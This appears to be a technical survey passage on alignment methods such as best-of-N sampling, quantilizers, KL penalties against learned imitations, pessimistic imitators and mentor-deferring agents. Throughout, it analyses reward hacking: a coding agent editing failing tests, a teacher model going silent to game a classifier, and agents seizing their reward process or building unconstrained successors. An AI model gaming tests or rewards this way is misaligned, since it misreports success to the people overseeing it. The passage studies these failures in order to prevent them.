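*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, a paper from 2024, derives the exact distribution when no two responses have the same reward. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) relies on a simple observation, which is that the winner scores no higher than y exactly when every draw scores no higher than y. If F(y) is the reference's probability of drawing a response that scores no higher than y, best-of-N returns y with probability

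F(y)^N − (F(y) − π_ref(y))^N.

With best-of-5, the coding agent's responses are 41% edited tests, 59% repairs and 0.2% reports of failure. The quantilizer with the same limit, q = 0.2, edits the test 50% of the time. Best-of-5 multiplies a response's probability by nearly five only at the very top of the ranking. A median response keeps about a third of its original probability, whereas the quantilizer drops it altogether. Best-of-N therefore raises proxy reward slightly less for the same worst case (0.88 against 0.90 here). With N = 20, the agent would edit the test in 88% of its runs.

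*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) reports that the KL divergence of best-of-N from the reference is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N. Even with 22,000 draws, this bound is only about 9 nats. Heavy tails are less harmful under best-of-N than under a KL budget. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) considers rewards whose tails shrink at least as fast as exp(−x^θ) for some θ > 0, a class that includes many heavy-tailed distributions. For these rewards, the expected reward of best-of-N grows no faster than (ln N)^(1/θ), which rules out the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart.

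That result caps the proxy reward but doesn't establish whether the responses are good, which depends on N. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that best-of-N with a large N overfits to the reward model's errors on responses that are rare under the reference, since a large sample is likely to contain some. In reply, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) measures success by win-rate, the chance that the chosen response is better than one drawn from the reference. It proves that best-of-N is optimal by this measure if developers tune N, but agrees that best-of-N hacks the reward when N is too large.

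Sriraman and Block also propose a variant of best-of-N whose performance does not decay as N grows. It penalizes a policy for any probability it gives a response beyond M times that response's probability under the reference. A quantilizer with q = 1/M never exceeds this limit, so the correction moves best-of-N towards quantilizing. Both of their results assume that the reward model usually ranks two responses correctly when both are drawn from the reference, so the reference also determines where there is reason to trust the reward.

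### When quantilizing has the best guarantee

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits the true reward of an action into the proxy U(a) and a hidden part I(a), which may be positive or negative. The base distribution D comes from human demonstrations. Carey calls the demonstrations k-adequate if

E_D[I(a)] ≥ −k,

which means that the demonstrators lose no more than k, on average, in ways that the proxy omits. The reasoning is that a teacher may leave things out of the stated goal so long as the teacher's own conduct shows them.

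If the hidden part never exceeds some c ≥ 0, a quantilizer has the guarantee

E_Q[U(a) + I(a)] ≥ E_Q[U(a)] − k/q − c·(1 − q)/q.

For the coding agent, k is 0.1 and c is zero, so the guarantee at q = 0.2 is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. This equals the true value in the table, so the example is a worst case.

The last term is there because hidden benefits in the demonstrations can mask hidden costs. Suppose an honest report of failure has a hidden benefit of one third because it also saves the user from releasing broken software. Reports make up 30% of the reference's responses, so they contribute 0.1 on average and cancel the hidden cost of the edited tests. The demonstrations now look faultless, with k = 0. But a quantilizer at q = 0.2 never reports failure and edits the test half the time, so it loses the whole benefit and incurs five times the hidden cost.

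The possible guarantees depend on whether the hidden reward's benefits and costs have limits. When benefits have a limit and costs do not, Carey shows, following Taylor, that some quantilizer has the best guarantee of any strategy. In that case, a strategy that gives any probability to an action the demonstrators never take has no guarantee, because the action's hidden cost could be arbitrarily large. When costs have a limit and benefits do not, the best guarantee comes from either maximizing the proxy or copying the demonstrators, and anything in between is worse. When neither has a limit, only exact imitation has a guarantee, because an enormous benefit could be offsetting an enormous cost in the demonstrations, and any change in how often each action is taken might upset that balance.

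A limit on hidden benefits seems reasonable for a narrow task such as repairing a program, where surprises are mostly unwelcome. It is harder to defend for an agent running a company, since ordinary business decisions can turn out far better or far worse than expected. According to MIRI, Taylor's paper acknowledges that quantilizers behave poorly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

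Even under the favourable assumption, developers need to know k before they can choose q. With k = 0.1, the coding agent's best guarantee is 0.69, at q = 0.7. If k were 0.5, the guarantee at q = 0.7 would be 0.11, lower than the 0.14 from plain imitation. Developers will find k hard to estimate, because it measures how much harm the base distribution does in ways that nobody is scoring.

### Three experiments

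Carey tested quantilization on three simple games with deliberately poor proxy rewards. For each game, Carey trained some networks to imitate all the human episodes and others to imitate only the top fraction q by proxy reward, with q as low as 0.01. Carey compared these networks with reinforcement learners that maximized the proxy.

| Game | True aim | Proxy reward | What the maximizer did | Human episodes |
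|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Drive out of a valley quickly | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill, short of the finish | 901 |
| Hopper | Keep a one-legged robot upright and moving forward | Average forward lean at the ankle | Leaned forward and fell over | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | Score highly without trapping the ball | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely | 380 |

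In all three games, the maximizers earned high proxy reward but low true reward, and the quantilizers earned more true reward than the maximizers. Only the Hopper quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat plain imitation. Larger values of q brought little improvement in Hopper, and in the other two games the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey says in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines, which overstates the results if imitation counts as a baseline.

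Quantilization worked in Hopper because people who leaned further forward also tended to travel further, so the top 1% of episodes by lean were better. Forward lean was useful for choosing among human attempts, even though it was a terrible thing to maximize. Quantilizers are meant for this situation, which depends on the demonstrations as much as on the proxy.

According to the theory, quantilizing should have worked in Pinball instead, because Pinball was the only one of the three games with a limit on hidden benefits, and so the only one where the guarantee applied. But the guarantee is for an exact quantilizer, and Carey's networks only approximated one from a sample of episodes. The top 1% of 380 games is about four games. In Pinball, lowering q did not clearly raise even the proxy reward, so the networks may have failed to reproduce the play that Carey had selected. A 2019 experiment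 on three small games can't settle how well quantilizing works for language models, but it suggests that developers should compare a quantilizer with its own base distribution before crediting it with any benefit.

### Where a safe base distribution might come from

Taylor suggested weighting each action by how likely a person would be to take it. Nobody can write down such a distribution, so the obvious substitute is a language model trained on human text. Adam Jermyn (2022) works through this option in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Developers would prompt the model to continue as a good person describing how they intend to carry out a task, sample about 1/q plans, and keep the best one.

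The prompt may not produce the right person, because someone who wrongly thinks they are good would fit it equally well. Asking for an unusually capable person gets better plans but also raises the odds of a bad outcome. For example, a biologist could invent something helpful that also makes pandemics easier to engineer.

Taking more samples has a similar effect. A single sample is about as safe and useful as a random good person, so it will not solve quantum chemistry. With many samples, the best plan may come from a simulated biologist more able than anyone alive. It may also come from something non-human that a model of human text can imitate, such as a deceptive AI posing as a biologist. In the rare part of the distribution, a brilliant plan and a dangerous one can receive similar proxy rewards. Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent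 that it is more powerful.

Quantilizing also takes a lot of computing power. Selection pressure grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples, so q = e^(−10) takes about 22,000 samples per decision and yields about 14 bits of selection. Jermyn expects the same computing power to be better used on a larger model trained for longer.

Commenters on the post disagree about which of these difficulties matters most. One argues that quantilizers were never supposed to make generative models safer, only to be safer than systems that don't start from a generative model, when the training distribution really is safe and the task needs only light filtering. The same commenter thinks the trade-off between filtering and safety is fairly unimportant compared with the danger that the training distribution was unsafe to begin with. The 1/q bound supports this ordering. Developers choose q, but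 they have to measure the model's expected harm, which q scales, and measuring rare harms takes an enormous number of samples.

A quantilizer also needs some variety in its base distribution. A very accurate model of one careful person would predict nearly the same action every time, leaving the quantilizer almost nothing to select from. If the model is less accurate, some of the variety comes from prediction errors, and the quantilizer then selects partly among those errors.

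MIRI gives a reason for optimism about quantilizers that depends on which actions are normal under the base distribution. An agent that only has to do well enough might build a maximizer to do the work, but a quantilizer will tend to avoid this if delegating to a maximizer is bizarre under the base distribution. In 2016 that was a natural assumption about people, but it is less natural for a base distribution drawn from the logs of coding agents that routinely start other agents and delegate to them.

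The quantilizer also must not supply its own candidates. Under a fixed base distribution, rewording a dangerous plan a thousand ways does not increase the small total probability of all its versions. If the system proposes the plans itself, it can fill the top fraction with variants of one plan, and the 1/q bound is then relative to a distribution the system has chosen.

Some proposals rely on a weaker assumption than a trustworthy model of good conduct. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies agents that observe a false reward in some states. An agent that chooses at random among the states with high observed reward does well if few of those states are corrupt. If 100 states show a reward of at least 0.9 and five of them are corrupt, the average true reward is at least 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. This method needs no demonstrator, but somebody has to know that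 only a small share of the states with high observed reward are corrupt. The paper notes that its bounds depend heavily on such assumptions.

In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) rely on several models without knowing which are safe. Their algorithm draws a response from one of k models at random and computes the probability each model assigns to it. It accepts the response with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k. After R rejected draws, it gives no answer. The risk of an unsafe response is then at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. If two models edit tests 0.1% of the time and a third always does, setting s = 2 and R = 10 limits the risk of an edited test to at most 1%.

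Here R multiplies the risk, as 1/q does for a quantilizer. The method does not protect against a fault that all the models share. Kalai and colleagues expect it to work better against a backdoor planted in one model than against jailbreaks, which often succeed on many models at once. The most serious practical limit is a lack of overlap between models, since even harmless language models may give very different probabilities to the same long text, and the algorithm then abstains most of the time.

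### Many choices in sequence

The bound weakens quickly if an agent quantilizes each of its decisions separately. One decision can become 1/q times as likely, so a sequence of m decisions can become (1/q)^m times as likely. With q = 1/8 and two decisions, the factor is 64. Quantilizing the pair as a single choice would keep it at 8.

Suppose an agent makes 20 small changes to a program, and at each step the base distribution is equally likely to choose either of two harmless versions. One combination of the 20 opens a security hole, and the base distribution produces it about once in a million runs. If the agent quantilizes each step at q = 0.5, it may take the higher-scoring version every time, and if those 20 versions together open the hole, it will do so in every run. If it quantilizes the whole plan at q = 0.5, it opens the hole at most twice in a million runs.

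The danger is harm that comes from a combination of steps. If each step does its own hidden harm, the harms add up, and the steps are independent, the expected total is still at most 1/q times what it would be under the reference. When early actions change later situations, as they did for the insulin controller, the limit has to apply to the states the agent reaches. If the agent reaches no state more than 1/q times as often as the reference does, the original bound holds for any harm that depends on individual states and adds up over time. A security hole spread over 20 changes isn't this kind of harm unless the definition of a state includes the history of changes.

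Choosing among whole plans is safer than choosing each step separately, but far less efficient. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* compares the two in a simple model where a sequence's reward is the average of its parts' rewards, and finds that selecting whole blocks becomes inefficient as they get longer. In a sequence of 100 independent choices, each good half the time, drawing every choice twice and keeping the better one takes 200 draws and makes about 75 of the choices good. To find a complete sequence with at least 75 good choices, developers would have to draw about 3.5 million sequences. They would also have to test them somewhere harmless, because an agent that has already sent an email or deleted a file can't go back and choose another plan.

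These drawbacks help explain why quantilizers remain mostly theoretical. LessWrong's *Quantilization* entry describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build. In the comments on a newsletter article from Forethought, a research organisation, a co-author writes that how to train one is an open problem. Best-of-N avoids the training problem by selecting among finished responses, but on a long task each of the N responses requires a complete run of the agent.

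## When the reference is only a learned imitation of trusted people

The KL penalty and the quantilizer both protect best when the reference is the behavior of careful people, but in practice developers have to use a model trained to predict a record of that behavior instead.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that replacing trusted people with a learned imitation of them can remove much of the protection. They assume only that the trusted people, whom they call demonstrators, avoid certain bad outcomes, but a policy that stays close to the imitation may not avoid even those.

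### Close to the imitation, far from the person

The demonstrator is τ, the imitation is β and the trained policy is π. Developers want KL(π ‖ τ) to be small, but the penalty makes KL(π ‖ β) small. Training the imitation makes KL(τ ‖ β) small by raising the probability that β gives to examples drawn from τ. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) explains that demonstrations are enough to estimate KL(τ ‖ β), whereas KL(β ‖ τ) requires the expert's own probabilities. People can't report the probability of everything they might have done.

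A small KL(τ ‖ β) means that the imitation seldom misses anything the demonstrator does. It is a much weaker limit on what else the imitation does. Cohen and colleagues give a counterexample with a single yes-or-no choice, which could be whether to edit a failing test. Suppose the demonstrator never edits tests, while the imitation and the trained policy both do so with probability 0.005. Then

KL(τ ‖ β) = ln(1/0.995) ≈ 0.005, KL(π ‖ β) = 0, and KL(π ‖ τ) = ∞.

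Lowering the rate of 0.005 brings the first figure as close to zero as anyone likes, and the last one stays infinite.

An imitation that edits one test in 200 may do little harm by itself. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction, and they answer six arguments to the contrary. The trouble starts when developers optimize a reward with a penalty for KL divergence from the imitation. Raising the probability of an edit from 0.005 to 1 adds only 5.3 nats to that divergence, whereas no finite reward could raise the probability above zero if the reference were the demonstrator, who never edits tests.

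### What a careful predictor cannot rule out

The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns an ideal Bayesian predictor, so it addresses whether better prediction could close the gap. The predictor starts with many hypotheses about how the demonstrator chooses actions and gives each a prior weight. It then reweights them by how well they predicted the record and takes the weighted average of their predictions as its own.

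Suppose a programmer's record contains a million decisions, all in Python, and no edited tests. One hypothesis is that the programmer never edits tests. Another is that the programmer never edits tests until the first project in a different language, and always does from then on. Both fit the record perfectly, so the record cannot change their relative weights. If the second hypothesis takes 20 more bits to write down, and each extra bit halves the prior weight, its weight stays at about a millionth of the first's, whether the record contains a million Python decisions or a billion.

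Suppose the agent is then given a project in Rust. An agent regularized to this predictor can edit the test for a penalty of ln(2^20), about 13.9 nats. The next edit adds no penalty, because the predictor conditions on everything done so far, including the agent's own actions, and only the odd hypothesis allows an edit. If the simple hypothesis instead allowed one edit in a thousand decisions, the total penalty for a thousand edits in a row would still be at most 13.9 nats. The penalty for the same run would be about 6,900 nats if it were measured against a real programmer who edits one test in a thousand, independently each time.

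The theorem extends this reasoning to any utility function U and any event E that has never happened before. Its proof runs as follows.

1. Some policy π* achieves a utility above v, where v is any target below the maximum. A program can find π* by searching through policies, so π* has a short description even if its behaviour looks complicated.
2. For every hypothesis ν, there is a twin that predicts exactly what ν predicts until E happens, and predicts π* afterwards. The twin's program is longer by at most Δ bits.
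3. Prior weight halves with each bit, so the twin starts with at least 2^(−Δ) of ν's weight. The two make identical predictions until E happens, so no amount of earlier data changes that ratio.
4. When E happens, the twins together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight, and they all predict π*. The predictor ξ therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that π* gives it.
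5. It follows that KL(π* ‖ ξ) is at most Δ·ln 2 nats over the whole of the agent's remaining life.

The number of extra bits is

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ(h)) + d,

where K is the length of the shortest program that computes or recognizes something, ξ(h) is the probability that the predictor gave to the history so far, and d is the fixed length of the code for the search. The demonstrators' character does not appear in the formula. The bound is the same if they would never behave like π* in any circumstances.

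The size of Δ depends on its terms. A utility that just adds up rewards has a very short program. The third term is harder to estimate, but we can approximate it because v can be adjusted to make the product a round number. Suppose the history has probability 2^(−1,000,000). Writing the exponent takes perhaps 28 bits, and another seven bring v within 1% of the maximum, which makes 35 bits, or about 24 nats. This term grows roughly with the logarithm of the history's length in bits, so a long history adds little to it.

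The agent can also copy the reference until E happens and still have its whole divergence budget left, because the divergence over a whole run is the expected sum of the divergences at each step. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) uses this identity to define its training target.

Cohen and colleagues assume that near-maximal reward indicates bad behavior. For instance, an agent might be able to secure the highest reward permanently only by taking control of the process that issues its rewards. If every near-optimal policy is of this kind, a safe KL budget must be small enough to exclude them all, which means below Δ·ln 2.

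### Why more data helps so little

The amount of training data does not appear in Δ either. More data affects the bound only because more simple events have already occurred, which leaves unprecedented events that are harder to describe. Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing the simplest new thing that happened to a person last month with the simplest new thing that happened in that person's second month of life.

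The effect is extremely weak. They prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, it eventually falls below ln ln ln t, which is only 1.2 when t is a trillion. The proof uses events of the form "the clock has reached step T". Some enormous values of T, such as 10^(10^10), have very short descriptions, so there is always a simple event of this form still to come.

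The proof also exposes a weakness in the practical argument. The agent needs a simple, new event that happens soon, but a milestone of that size lies far beyond any agent's lifetime. Cohen and colleagues rely instead on experience with self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions all the time despite their developers' enormous datasets. This observation is fair, but it doesn't follow from the proposition.

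### What the theorem assumes

The largest idealization is the predictor. Cohen and colleagues use Solomonoff induction, which considers every computable way of generating the data and gives each a prior weight of 2 to the power of minus its program's length. No computer can do this exactly. They defend it as a formal model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so a failure there is a warning about learning systems that come closer to it. They also cite the view that neural networks generalize well because they share Solomonoff induction's preference for short programs, but they concede that nobody can take this for granted.

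The theorem also shows only that a suitable policy exists. An agent still has to be capable enough to find that policy, recognize the new event and carry out the plan.

Real imitators may not spread probability as widely as the theorem requires. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, trained neural networks to imitate experts on simulated robot tasks, such as opening a door with a mechanical hand. Away from the demonstrations, where the predictions should have been least certain, the predicted variance collapsed to nearly zero. When these networks were used as references, the KL penalty became very large, because for normal distributions it contains the squared distance between the two means divided by twice the reference's variance. A tenfold drop in the standard deviation multiplies that term by a hundred.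 The penalty then pulled the policy towards the network's poor predictions for states that no expert had visited, and learning became slow and unstable.

Rudner and colleagues fixed this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data, and performance improved greatly. This was the right fix for robots that were learning too slowly. For a much stronger optimizer, however, that uncertainty in unfamiliar states is the weakness the theorem describes. An overconfident imitation is no safer, because it ties the policy to an arbitrary guess.

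Replacing KL with another measure doesn't necessarily help. Cohen and colleagues examine total variation distance, which adds up the absolute differences between two policies' probabilities. Under a total variation limit, the only actions whose probability rises are those that maximize expected utility, even if the reference copies the demonstrator perfectly. A KL limit at least rules out any action to which the reference assigns zero probability.

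### A teacher that learns to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model that is now several generations old. Their agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, a small classifier scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received the score as its reward. Each episode ended after 256 tokens. Mixtral was also the reference, so an untrained agent would have written the teacher's lines just as Mixtral does.

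They first tried the usual method, a fixed KL penalty per token, but could not tune it. Once the agent found a high-scoring strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. They then built the limit into the policy network. The agent had a KL budget for the whole episode, and one of the network's outputs set the share of the remaining budget to use on the next token. During training, the total budget rose gradually from zero to 10 or 20 nats. They trained three agents with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

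With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave the empty reply a neutral 0.5. Rewards accumulated over the episode, so the agent gained by fitting in more of these exchanges, and it even switched from double to single spacing to make room for them. With 10 nats, the agent could not change the spacing or guarantee silence, but it used nearly all its budget to move toward silence and sometimes achieved it. Most of the divergence came in the first few replies.

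GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons that the agent with the larger budget won.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against the base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against the base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

The 95% confidence intervals extend at most about five points either way. The judge was a weak model even by 2024 standards, but the margins are large, and a reader of the transcripts would be unlikely to disagree with it.

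A policy 10 nats from the reference can concentrate on behaviour that the reference produces about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly gives no answer to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." They infer that the trained teacher was more than 10 nats from the people who wrote the training text, although it stayed within 10 nats of Mixtral. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody can measure the teacher's distance from those people.

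The experiment doesn't test one step of the theory. In the theorem, a near-optimal policy is simple because a short program can find it by searching for high reward. Silence is simple for other reasons, and it happened to score well under this reward. The experiment therefore supports the claim that an optimizer can easily push an imitation into simple behaviour, but not the claim that high reward makes a policy simple. Because it used only one reference model, it also can't show whether more training data would have helped.

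### Total budgets and per-token budgets

Cohen and colleagues trained the agents further on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the average allowance per token. The 20-nat agent now had about 0.04 nats per token, the same as the 10-nat agent had at 256 tokens. The 10-nat teacher was silent about as often as before, and the 20-nat teacher was silent more often, although a smaller allowance might be expected to make the teacher behave more normally.

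This happens because most of the agent's KL divergence comes from the switch to silence. After a few silent turns, Mixtral itself predicts another, so staying silent adds almost no divergence, and in a longer episode more of the conversation comes after the switch. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to think in terms of total KL divergence.

A fixed penalty also weakens as tasks get longer. Suppose a switch adds C nats of divergence from the reference once, then raises the reward by g in every exchange. The added reward exceeds the penalty after βC/g exchanges. With β = 0.1, C = 14 and g = 0.05, that is 28 exchanges, so the same penalty prevents the switch in a short conversation but not in a long one.

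In the forum post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, the writer hopes that training methods which limit changes in a model's action probabilities will also make bizarre solutions rarer. A reply suggests that the KL penalty mostly keeps sentences natural and barely constrains long-term plans, so a model can still reason its way to blatant reward hacking in well-written paragraphs. In the LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a reader proposes applying the penalty at several scales, from single tokens to a summary of the whole conversation. A summary of the silent lesson would presumably look strange even though each empty reply followed naturally from the last. The reader adds that someone would have to test whether unusual summaries are actually improbable.

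### An imitator that asks for help

The predictor's weakness is that it averages over hypotheses, so an action keeps some probability as long as any hypothesis with weight allows it. Cohen and colleagues propose a reference that takes the lowest probability instead of the average, a design they adopt from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021).

The pessimistic imitator ranks its hypotheses by current weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those above it. For each action, it uses the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses assigns. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and the imitator hands the decision to the demonstrator with the leftover probability.

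Suppose it has two equally weighted hypotheses about what a programmer does with a failing test.

| Response | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Ordinary average | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes the bug | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Reports failure | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Edits the test | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Asks the demonstrator | – | – | – | 0.20 |

The ordinary average reproduces the reference policy from the coding example, including its 10% rate of edited tests. If hypothesis A is true, those edits come entirely from the predictor's uncertainty. The pessimistic imitator responds to the same uncertainty by asking for help.

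The guarantee has two parts. Let w be the prior weight of the true hypothesis. If α is less than δ·w, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true hypothesis never drops out of the set. As long as it stays in, the minimum cannot exceed the demonstrator's own probability for any action. Writing ν for the imitator, this gives

KL(π ‖ ν) ≥ KL(π ‖ τ),

so every policy within a given budget of the imitator is within the same budget of the demonstrator. If the demonstrator never takes an action, no policy with a finite budget can take it. Cohen and colleagues summarize the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

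In the Rust project, the imitator keeps both hypotheses about the programmer if α is below about one in a million. Under one, the programmer never edits tests, and under the other, the programmer always does, so no action has positive probability under both. The imitator therefore has to ask, and a single answer permanently eliminates one hypothesis. An absurd hypothesis now leads the imitator to ask a question, whereas before it gave the optimizer something to exploit.

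Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the cubes of an agent's probabilities of asking a question at each step have a finite expected sum over all time. The agent therefore tends to ask less often, but the result doesn't limit the total number of questions, which may be infinite. For example, asking with probability 1/√t at step t satisfies the condition and produces about 2,000 questions in the first million steps.

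They also ran a toy simulation in which an employee of a travel agency chooses restaurant features for three fussy clients. The imitator had 3^12 (about half a million) hypotheses and an α of 10^(−14). After 1,000 steps, the hypotheses still in the set gave one choice probabilities from 11% to 44%, and the imitator used the lowest. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, no client quit, and the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times per run. Three-eighths of the steps involved a client's request, so it asked for help with about 4% of requests.

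The proven bound is much weaker than this performance. With equal prior weights, the formula for the toy example limits the sum of the cubes to about 2 × 10^50, although the sum over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768. The bound grows with the cube of 1/α, and α must be smaller than w.

Developers also cannot easily choose α, because they don't know how much prior weight the imitator gives the true hypothesis. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda offer no general way to estimate it. They also assume that the true hypothesis is among those the imitator considers, but admit that this is often unrealistic for real demonstrators.

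The remedy also requires a lot of computing, because the set can contain up to 1/α hypotheses and the imitator needs a prediction from each of them for every action. An ordinary language model produces a single prediction and keeps no list of hypotheses to take a minimum over. Cohen and colleagues therefore could not test their remedy, and they call for a major industry effort to build a usable approximation. They think an ensemble of models might be a first step, but they are reluctant to recommend one where catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant hypotheses.

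That reluctance is reasonable. Networks trained on the same demonstrations are all uncertain about the same unfamiliar situations, so each may give a small probability to an action that no demonstrator would take. Even the lowest of these probabilities would be above zero, and an optimizer could amplify it.

The remedy also limits what an agent can achieve. A reader in the LessWrong discussion objects that it works only until someone wants an AI to do what they could not do themselves. Another answers that anyone who can extend past rewards to a new situation can probably extend normal behaviour to it as well. The reply is that rewards apply more widely, because a person can sensibly reward a cure for malaria even if they would never have taken the steps towards it. Cohen and colleagues accept much of the objection. They aim for an agent that does somewhat better than people and avoids catastrophe,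 and they say they do not know how to reach the best possible performance.

### Later work on deferring to people

The consensus sampling of Kalai and colleagues is a practical relative of the pessimistic imitator, because it averages the lowest probabilities that several existing models assign to a response and abstains when the models disagree. If it uses only the single lowest probability, one bad model can force it to abstain. Z, a measure of the models' overlap, is the sum of these averages over all responses. The probability that the algorithm gives no answer after R draws is (1 − Z)^R, which is about 90% for Z = 0.01 and R = 10.

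In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) use a measure of similarity between situations instead of Bayesian hypotheses. Their agent asks a mentor for help when its situation is unlike any it has seen before. They prove that both the rate of asking and the average shortfall from the mentor's performance fall towards zero, even when some mistakes are irreversible. The proof requires a measure under which knowledge carries over between similar situations, and finding one for open-ended text or code is hard.

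Their guarantee also weakens as situations become more complex. If describing a situation takes n numbers, the total shortfall over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). With n = 10, reducing the average shortfall tenfold takes 10^22 times as many steps.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses the predictor's open-mindedness as a safeguard. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward of −L is possible, where L is very large. After a long run of good rewards, it can gain little more but could lose a great deal. When something unprecedented happens, the agent can't rule out that −L will follow forever, for the same reason that the ideal imitator couldn't rule out a sudden change in the demonstrator. If L is a billion, a probability of two in a billion brings the agent's expected value below −1, and at that point a mentor takes over.

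Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is at least 2^(K(E)+C), for some constant C, the optimizing part of the agent never causes E before a mentor has. They also prove that the agent eventually matches or outperforms its best mentor almost all the time. Unlike a KL-regularized policy, the agent maximizes reward freely in familiar situations and needs no model of what the mentor would do there.

This agent is not computable either, and each additional bit in the description of a catastrophe doubles the required L. The proven limit on how often the agent defers for safety is finite but grows with L. With L at one billion and a discount factor of 0.99, the limit exceeds 100 billion steps. The agent avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, and its safety depends on its mentors never causing the catastrophe themselves. Ebtekar and Cohen also leave open the problem that the agent might build a successor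 without the handcuffs, and a mentor who took over from the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

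## How training keeps, strengthens or removes flaws already in the reference

Any learned reference has faults before reward training begins. Training with a KL penalty can leave a fault as common as it was, make it more common, or nearly remove it, depending on the reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives an exact formula for the change. The paper studies sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false belief, but the formula covers any behaviour that someone can recognise in a response.

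### What decides whether a behaviour spreads

The KL-regularized optimum π* multiplies each response's reference probability by the weight w(y) = exp(r(y)/β) and divides by Z, the average weight under the reference. Let g(y) be 1 if a response shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. The behaviour's frequency after training is then E_ref[g·w]/Z, and subtracting its frequency before training gives

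E_π*[g] − E_ref[g] = ( E_ref[g·w] − E_ref[g]·E_ref[w] ) / Z = Cov_ref(g, w) / Z.

(Shapira and colleagues write β for the inverse of the KL coefficient, so their version contains exp(βr).) The covariance is positive when responses with the behaviour tend to have higher weights. It uses only averages over the reference, so developers can sample the reference, score the samples and predict the direction of the change before training.

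For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the formula becomes simpler. Let p be the behaviour's frequency under the reference, m₁ the average weight of the responses that show it, and m₀ the average weight of the rest. Then

change in frequency = p(1 − p)·(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

For the coding agent that sometimes edits a failing test, with β = 0.25, p is 0.1, m₁ is 54.6, m₀ is 17.1 and Z is 20.85. The rate of edited tests rises by 0.09 × 37.5 / 20.85, or about 16 percentage points, from 10% to the 26% found earlier. The following results keep the average weights m₁ and m₀ fixed and vary only the starting rate p.

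| Rate under the reference | Rate after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | +0.2 |
| 10% | 26% | +16 |
| 50% | 76% | +26 |
| 90% | 97% | +7 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 |

Training of this kind works by moving probability between responses that show the behaviour and responses that do not. If the reference shows the behaviour 0% or 100% of the time, one of those groups is empty, so training cannot change the rate. Shapira and colleagues mention that a model that sticks to what it knows, whatever the user believes, has little sycophancy for training to amplify. But if the reference gives in to every mistaken user, no reward can correct it. At 99.9%, correction is possible, but developers need a reward gap of about 6.9β just to halve the rate.

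*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) provides some evidence that a low starting rate of harmful behaviour protects a model. In one environment where harmful behaviour could earn reward, some safety-trained chat models learned little or none of it. Two base models of the same size, given the same training, learned about as much as the smallest chat models. Safety training, rather than size, therefore protected the chat models, though its effect varies with the design of the environment.

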